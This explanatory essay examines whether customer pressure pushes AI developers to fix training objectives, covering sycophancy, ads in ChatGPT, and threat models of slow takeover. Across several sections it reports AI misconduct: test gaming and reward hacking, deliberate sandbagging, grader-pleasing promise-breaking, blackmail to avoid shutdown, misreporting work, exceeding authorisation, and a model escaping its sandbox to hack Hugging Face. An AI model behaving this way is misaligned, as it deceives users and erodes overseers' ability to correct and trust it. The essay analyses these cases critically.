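Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

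OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, and these subscribers were not asking for it back. A model can also be warm without flattering its users, and a novelist who wants an enthusiastic writing partner may come to no harm. But OpenAI had warned in May that sycophancy could contribute to emotional over-reliance, and people who rely too heavily on a model are likely to object most strongly to losing it. A company therefore can't tell from customer pressure whether people want to keep a model because it helps them or because they can't do without it.

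OpenAI said that the feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It's unclear whether OpenAI changed its reward signals or relied on instructions. Subscribers had more visible influence over how ChatGPT behaved than the advertisers who boycotted Facebook had over its feed, and they used that influence to ask for a more agreeable assistant.

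OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were again revolting, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model remained available to developers through the company's API, which lets other companies' software use its models.

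The second protest probably failed because the protesters had become a tiny share of OpenAI's customers. OpenAI had won over most of the others by making newer models friendlier. Similarly, YouTube won back most of its advertisers with safer ad placements, while a few held out for further changes.

### Code that passes the tests and does nothing else

Developers who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, complained that it sometimes made their tests pass without solving the problem. Suppose a developer wants a function that squares numbers and writes tests to check that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. A function that returns 4 for 2, 9 for 3, and zero for everything else passes both tests. If a company trains a model by rewarding it when tests pass, the model gets the same reward for this function as for one that squares every number.

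Anthropic knew about the behavior when it released the model. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical report that accompanied the model, describes reward hacking in *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps by itself. Anthropic had noticed that Claude occasionally wrote code that just returned the values a test expected, or edited the test to match its faulty code. This typically happened after the model had tried several general solutions and failed, especially when the tests contradicted each other.

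When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said both were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them. Anthropic (2025) treated reward hacking as a specific risk to evaluate in the new models' system card. Taucher (2025), a user who read the card, quoted its definition of reward hacking and its admission about Claude 3.7 Sonnet to fellow users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

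Anthropic corrected some of the numbers in that card in September 2025 because it had published wrong results for one test, "Claude Code Impossible Tasks". Customers can tell when their own code breaks, but they depend on the company to measure how often the model cheats in general.

The problem persisted in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives results for tasks that have no honest solution. A model can only admit failure or cheat. Anthropic ran the tests both with and without an instruction not to cheat:

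| Type of impossible task | Model | Cheating rate without the instruction | Cheating rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems less often than any earlier Claude model, but it still cheated on more than a third of them. The rate in everyday use must be much lower, since most tasks have a solution. This drop in cheating may be less certain than it looks. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would be the case if Anthropic ran 40 attempts in each condition. If so, the two models' results without the instruction differ by only three attempts.

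The instruction not to cheat nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on coding tasks, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often on screen tasks with the instruction than without it. Customers can write such an instruction, but like Grok's system prompt, it does not change the training objective. The same summary lists subtler faults in Mythos Preview, such as inventing input data, citing sources it had not consulted and reinterpreting the problem without saying so. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* collects passages on the subject from 13 of Anthropic's model reports, also ending with Mythos Preview's.

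### Why coding customers had more influence

Coding customers come closer to meeting the five conditions for a successful boycott than any advertiser did. They notice when a model writes a program that handles only the test cases, because the program fails when someone uses it for anything else. They can also trace the fault to the model by reading the code it wrote.

Paying customers also have financial influence over AI companies. Anthropic earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, and a software developer can often switch to a rival's model by changing a setting. When a customer leaves, the company loses that revenue, whereas in an ad auction another bidder takes the departing advertiser's place. The threat of leaving also lasts, because developers choose a model again with every project.

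Anthropic had no easy remedy like YouTube's ad placement changes in 2017, because it can't move bad code away from the customer who asked for it. It has to make the model write better code, which probably means changing the tests or rewards used in training so that a program that only looks correct scores lower. That would change the training objective and improve the product that customers pay for.

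It is unclear how much of the improvement customers caused. Anthropic had found the fault in its own tests, and a company that sells a coding assistant has reason to fix it before anyone complains. Complaints may have made the work a higher priority. But customers didn't have to force the company to act against its own interests, as advertisers would have to with a platform that profits from engagement.

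Customers also complain only about the cheating they catch. If a model cheats 100 times and its customers catch 80 cases, a company that fixes every complaint leaves 20 in place, and the model then seems honest to them. People who later use software the model wrote may run into the remaining defects without knowing that an AI system wrote it.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

Until 2026 OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT mainly through subscriptions. In January it announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would also show ads. It promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Before the ads, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* had reported a similar statement about time spent in ChatGPT.

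The last promise directly concerns the optimization objective, and OpenAI made it before it had any advertisers. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps it. In 2025 OpenAI looked at usage patterns, along with ratings, when it tested whether a new model was ready to release. A model could therefore become more habit-forming even if no reward signal measured time spent using it, because managers might keep choosing the versions that people used more.

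OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), users can avoid ads by paying for a more expensive plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats and reactions to ads. Someone asking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer.

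OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes an auction in which relevance counts as well as the bid. Advertisers set the most they will pay for a click or a thousand views, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click. They can describe the conversations they want to appear in, but they can't choose exact words or guarantee a placement. They can also ask the system to optimize for purchases or other results.

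ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue, which projects its recent pace over a full year, passed $100 million in the spring, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain*, and $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a pace of $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday (November 30). The last figure may reflect a brief seasonal peak.

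Actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower than these figures. If the annualized pace never exceeded $1 billion before September or $2 billion before Cyber Monday, and stays at $3 billion through December, the year's total can't exceed about $1.3 billion. That would be less than 4% of the $35 billion in total revenue OpenAI has projected for the year, and about half the $2.5 billion it had aimed to earn from ads. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* called that ad target all but impossible.

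Few advertisers could hurt OpenAI by leaving. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the company had more than 100,000 advertisers by October. At the pre-holiday pace of spending, that averages less than $20,000 a year each. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) states that most campaigns now bid on clicks or outcomes. Like Facebook's direct-response advertisers in 2020, these companies have little reason to join a boycott.

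### What advertisers would notice

OpenAI tells advertisers how many people saw and clicked on an ad, what it cost, and how many bought something. It doesn't show them the conversations. This protects users' privacy, but companies can't check what ChatGPT wrote just above their ads.

Outsiders would also have trouble finding bad ad placements. In 2017 the Times could open a YouTube video and photograph the ad on it. A ChatGPT conversation is private, and another person who asks the same question may get a different answer and a different ad. Evidence of a bad placement would have to come from the user, who may not think anything is wrong.

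Advertisers have asked for more control. In August OpenAI began testing context exclusions with a small group of them, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ad exclusions give brands safeguards as targeting gaps persist*. OpenAI now offers "Negative Phrases", but only to advertisers that qualify. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT ads add exclusions, but targeting controls still lag* points out that OpenAI still makes most of the decisions about what ads appear next to, and that brands can't see how its software classifies a conversation.

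These requests concern placement, as advertisers' requests to YouTube did. In a survey by the verification vendor IAS and the pollster YouGov, which EMARKETER cites, 28% of American ad buyers said they would advertise in AI-generated content only if it was brand safe. Another complaint is that the ads are irrelevant. The research firm SE Ranking found that 14.4% of ChatGPT ads had nothing to do with the user's question.

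Brands may risk more by advertising beside a chatbot's answer than beside a social media post. AdExchanger notes that people tend to treat a chatbot as a trusted adviser, so a brand that appears next to a false answer may seem to endorse it. Advertisers therefore have a reason to care about accuracy, but only about errors that someone notices and connects to the brand.

OpenAI's placement rules keep ads away from the worst material, but they also prevent advertisers from seeing some important harms. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, rule out ads in conversations about self-harm, grief or serious financial hardship, and in conversations where the user shows "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". This is humane, but it means that OpenAI's software looks for signs of dependence and withholds ads when it finds them. If ChatGPT's own behavior had encouraged the dependence,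 no advertiser would have an ad in the conversation to complain about. OpenAI may respond to such users in other ways, but not because of pressure from advertisers.

Advertisers also wouldn't necessarily object if OpenAI broke its promise to keep ads from influencing ChatGPT's answers. A hotel chain whose bookings rose because ChatGPT had started praising its hotels would see only a successful campaign. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users couldn't detect the change either, because they have no access to the training process and can't tell whether someone has adjusted an answer to favor a product. Rival hotels might notice falling sales but would struggle to find the cause. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, and doing so would risk the trust that keeps subscribers paying.

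### Rivals with and without ads

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads. It argues that if a user can't sleep, an assistant should explore causes such as stress and habits, but one that depends on ads also has a reason to steer the conversation toward something to buy. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers would create an incentive to keep people using Claude longer, although the most helpful conversation may be a short one.

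The argument suits Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and so gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, with its more than a billion weekly users. Anthropic also hasn't ruled out ads permanently, and has promised only to be open about its reasons if it changes its mind. Selling subscriptions doesn't remove the incentive to please people either. ChatGPT had no ads when it became sycophantic in April 2025, and paying customers asked for GPT-4o back four months later.

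Still, the contrast between ads and subscriptions in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' model of harmful content probably applies to assistants too, and computing costs strengthen it. A company selling subscriptions at a fixed price has to pay for the computing power used by the extra messages that a habit-forming assistant prompts, and it profits only if the habit also makes people renew.

Google has extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search engine, to ten more countries, and in the United States it now shows them after follow-up questions (Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). A job listing at Google DeepMind suggests that its Gemini assistant may get ads next, according to Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. People who dislike ads can still choose Claude or pay for ChatGPT, but fewer free alternatives will remain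 as more assistants adopt ads.

### The QuitGPT campaign

In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began in response to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a group supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration agency ICE's use of a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model. The campaign grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon work after refusing to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

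The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on February 28 from the day before, while downloads of Claude also rose. The organizers soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, but that count included people who had only signed up on their website or shared their messages. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and many people who deleted it had probably never paid.

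Even if all 1.5 million had canceled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $360 million over a year, or about 1% of its projected revenue for 2026. The real loss was surely smaller, and OpenAI would also have saved the cost of answering those users' questions. By the end of August, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users.

Within days, OpenAI amended the Pentagon agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Criticism from its own employees and the press probably mattered as much as the cancellations. The amendment restricted how one customer could use the models, so it was closest to a content-rule change. OpenAI kept the contract, and none of the campaign's demands required it to train ChatGPT differently.

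TechRadar reported that other subscribers were threatening to cancel that same month because OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o. Unless subscribers say why they cancel, OpenAI can't tell those who object to a military contract from those who miss a friendlier chatbot.

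## Whether customer pressure would work on more capable AI

Developers who buy coding help from an AI company have more influence over it than boycotting advertisers had over Facebook, because bad code hurts the people who pay for it. Companies now give AI agents larger jobs, such as handling payments or running whole software projects. Optimists expect customers to insist on well-behaved systems as mistakes become more expensive. Pessimists think customers will get systems that appear to behave well, and that the difference between apparent and actual behavior will grow as the systems improve.

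### Why reliability might be enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth a company's money, although they also see a role for regulation.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and saves $5 of a clerk's time on each. Once in every 1,000 invoices it pays the wrong party, which costs $2,000. Errors then cost $2 per invoice on average, and the company still gains $3. If the agent also made larger payments, where a mistake costs $20,000, the same error rate would cost $20 per payment, and the company would do better to keep the clerk for those. An agent that made the mistake once in 10,000 payments would cost only $2 per payment in errors, so the company would use it. Customers therefore demand fewer errors as they delegate more, and a developer that wants the most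 valuable work has to meet the higher standard.

Business customers can also enforce that standard better than advertisers could. They can run two competing agents on last year's invoices, compare the results with their accountants' work, and buy the better one. Their records show which agent made a payment.

In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he expected developers to fix safety problems instead of working around them and releasing the system again. He thought so partly because a catastrophe would hurt developers as much as anyone else.

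Some developers already compete on claims about alignment. The Next Web (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model its most intelligent and aligned system to date. A company probably wouldn't advertise alignment unless it thought buyers cared, though the claim is easy to make.

The safer company won in self-driving taxis, but a regulator helped, so the case is limited evidence that customer pressure works. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, dragged a pedestrian underneath it in San Francisco. GM stopped funding the service a year later, while Cruise's more careful rival, Waymo, expanded. California had suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the accident, so riders never had to decide whether to stay away.

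### Why customers might reward the wrong thing

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets out the best-known version of the opposite view. In the first half, Christiano argues that machine learning will make people much better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow catastrophe. For example, an investor can tell every month whether an AI adviser is reassuring and whether the account statement looks healthy, but may need thirty years to find out whether the advice was good. A developer that trains the adviser on renewals and ratings will make it more reassuring. Christiano expected that companies would eventually make much of their profit by manipulating consumers, while the usual measures of success kept rising.

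If Christiano is right, even very strong customer pressure could make things worse, because it would push developers to optimize for whatever customers can see. Sycophancy in ChatGPT was a mild example of this problem.

One objection is that people have long relied on crude measures without losing control. Governments judge schools by test scores, for example, and parents and teachers complain when schools teach to the test. But they can do this only because they know what a good lesson looks like. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Customers in that world could still cancel their contracts, but they might not be able to tell when they should.

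Customer pressure could also fail when AI systems are honest and customers are not fooled. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. The processes in its title are "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process", in a passage quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. In one story, automated companies trade mostly with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Every customer in the web is another automated company, and each gets what it ordered. If one company slows down to spare the people outside, its customers buy from a faster one.

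Critics have replied that a company whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, so competition wouldn't force it to act against them. This is a good answer for shareholders, but a weaker one for people who need clean air and water but own no shares and buy nothing from the web. The harm to them is an externality, like the harm to the women in Grok's pictures.

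Customer pressure also works only if the developer can still replace a bad product, because customers learn that it is bad by using it. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once AI systems are collectively much more powerful than humans, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose the rollback, and most of them would be AI systems.

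Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon argued in 2019 that learning to align recommender systems would be useful practice for aligning more powerful AI, since both pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want. *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021), by Jonathan Stray, Vendrov, Nixon and others, describes cases where companies changed their recommenders to serve values such as well-being and accuracy. The companies usually trained software to recognize a problem and adjusted the ranking accordingly, as YouTube did with borderline videos. This often worked, but they dealt with problems one at a time and seldom involved users.

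Users pay for assistants but not for feeds, so optimists can argue that the record of feeds is weak evidence about assistants. But an agent can also do things that no feed could, such as deleting files or sending money. Fixing problems one at a time is a worse method when the first occurrence may do serious harm.

### A model that follows its grader

The two sides disagree most about systems that behave well only where someone checks. Some experimental evidence on this first appeared in 2026.

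In reinforcement learning, a *grader* scores the model. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its developer intends will act the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, changed a model's beliefs about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They studied versions of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, that were saved during its training.

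Researchers had an AI system write thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts, then trained two copies of the same model on different sets of them. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. These preferences were reversed in the second set. None of the documents described how AI models responded, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

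Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task they could finish only by using it. The researchers measured how much the grader's supposed preference mattered:

gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
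| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could get ahead by falsifying reports to a regulator, and in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders. Much less changed over training when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and left the grader out, so the shift toward the grader wasn't just a general improvement at following instructions the model had read about.

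Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests, but it sometimes wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users favored the grader.

The o3 versions had no safety training, and no customer ever used them. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. But the paper cites similar signs in newer models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone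 checks".

A company that tries out an agent before buying it acts as another grader. Suppose the company reviews one task in five and the agent can tell which ones. If the agent broke its instructions at the late version's two rates, 9% on reviewed tasks and 87% on the rest, the company would see a 9% rate, but the rate across all tasks would be about 71%. This goes well beyond the experiment, which varied what the grader rewarded, not whether the agent's work was reviewed. But it shows why a customer's own records may become less reliable as agents get better at recognizing a test.

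The table also gives some support for optimism. When the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one (9% against 24%). A model that follows its grader closely will behave well wherever the grading is good. Customers who check thoroughly, in ways the agent can't predict, would then get better behavior from more capable systems, though this wouldn't help with behavior that nobody checks.

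### Removing the symptom

A customer who reports a fault gives the developer an example to train on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of training on examples very close to the fault a developer has found.

Anthropic had found in 2025 that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In two others, it could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of attempts across the three. The researchers gave copies of it different kinds of extra training and measured the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

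| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

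The last two methods worked equally well in this table, but their results differed in a broader automated audit that Anthropic ran with situations unlike the three dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in the audit. The copy trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior, although it had seen far less material, none of which put an AI system in a dilemma.

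Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a blackmail test is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Anthropic had trained two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had trained differently.

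Fixing what a customer has complained about carries the same risk. Suppose a customer reports that an agent altered a sales report to hit a target. The developer trains the agent on a thousand dilemmas about sales reports, and when the customer tries again, the agent refuses. The customer is satisfied, but the agent may still falsify a safety inspection. Worse, people have lost the warning sign they had in the sales reports. When YouTube took ads off harmful videos, advertisers also lost sight of a problem that remained, but outsiders could still look up the videos, which they can't do with a tendency inside a model.

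In the worked example of the platform with 100 hours to sell, changing the objective cost more than hiding the harm. In the study, however, Anthropic's deeper remedy needed only about one twenty-eighth as much training material as the narrow one. This is some reason for optimism, because a developer that knows it has little reason to choose the narrow remedy. But Anthropic learned it only because it kept a second set of tests that it hadn't trained on. A customer whose complaint has gone away has no reason to run such tests, and most customers wouldn't be able to.

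The experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the audit covers a limited range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, which is the problem in the o3 study.

### Who found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to the user.

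Jain gave The Wall Street Journal more detail, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026) relayed. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also sometimes continued without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

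OpenAI's researchers found these faults in internal tests, before any customer had the model. Customers would have found some of them too. A programmer who asks for one bug fix and finds that the agent also changed the security settings will complain. A false report is harder to catch, because it hides the evidence the customer would need. A customer who is told that an agent ran all the tests may not learn that it didn't until the software fails, and may then blame the software.

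Customers might even have preferred the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at first because it was less lazy, meaning that it gave up less often when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between preventing this laziness and keeping a model within its authority. People notice at once when an agent stops halfway through a job, and they complain. A developer that trains that habit away and checks only whether the job gets done may also teach the agent to push past limits.

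The decision partly fits the optimists' account. OpenAI gave up a stronger product the day before its annual developer conference, while it was competing with Anthropic for the same programmers. It may well have expected to lose more customers by releasing an agent that misreported its work than by delaying. But it had other reasons too. Its agents had caused a series of incidents that summer, governments were watching, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI did not say that customers had influenced it.

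The worst of those incidents involved no customers who could have stopped buying, because the model responsible wasn't for sale. OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes the hack to an unreleased model that had escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

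OpenAI later said it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and delayed certain larger runs until August 28. It also extended its monitoring of models in training. In late September, the new monitoring system flagged another agent within 15 minutes after it got around internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

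The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Customers comparing two models see the price, speed and quality of the answers, but not what happened during training. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use the savings to lower its price or improve its product, so ordinary customer pressure discourages this kind of safety measure.

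OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's staff may use it. The test can catch faults that no customer would encounter, but it depends on the developer to set the standard and follow it.

### What could make customers stronger

Five measures could each supply a condition that a boycott needs to change an objective and that customers of capable AI would otherwise lack.

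| Measure | Missing condition it supplies | How |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in the developer | Noticing the harm | They test versions and internal uses that customers never see |
| Incident disclosure | Tracing the harm to the developer | Customers learn of failures that happened to someone else |
| Procurement terms | Refusing a superficial remedy | The contract says what counts as a repair |
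| Insurance | Keeping up the pressure | The premium reflects the risk every year |
| Liability | Putting enough money at risk | The developer pays for harm to people who aren't its customers |

Outside testers have already found problems that customers had not reported. Axios reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The few evaluators who now work inside a developer can also examine models in training and how staff use them. But they need the developer's permission to be there, much as verification vendors need a platform's cooperation to check its ads. The Anthropic study also gives evaluators good reason to keep some of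 their tests secret from the people who train the model.

Disclosure would help customers most if it named the company and described the failure. California's frontier AI law, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, generally within 15 days. The office keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so customers couldn't use them to compare developers. In May 2026, OpenAI described how its practices fit this law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. It has also published accounts of some incidents. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the one at Hugging Face. As long as developers choose what to publish, the company that discloses the most may look the most dangerous.

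A large buyer could write better remedies into its contracts. It could require the developer, after any serious fault, to pass tests that it hadn't trained on, and could withhold payment until then. It could also ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If a developer already prepares such documents, a buyer can reasonably ask to read them.

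Governments are the most obvious customers to apply this pressure, since they spend a lot and can impose the same terms on every supplier. But they may instead press for fewer safeguards. The Pentagon, which had dropped Anthropic because of the company's limits on surveillance and weapons, affirmed a ban on Anthropic's Mythos in September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

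A shop with ten employees can't audit an AI agent, but an insurer that covers thousands of shops can, and it can charge more to cover the agents that fail. Insuring them is hard, though, because many shops will use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $20 million will fall short less than once in 500 years. If one fault in a shared model causes all of them, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. Many insurers would refuse to cover that, which would leave customers without an insurer to check the most widely used models, whose faults would do the most damage.

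Liability is the only one of the five measures that directly makes the developer pay for harm to strangers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It does not cover a business's purely financial losses, so companies would still depend on their contracts to recover those.

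A court cannot collect more from a developer than the developer has. Suppose a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is at most $50 million, so liability gives it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face might be such a case.
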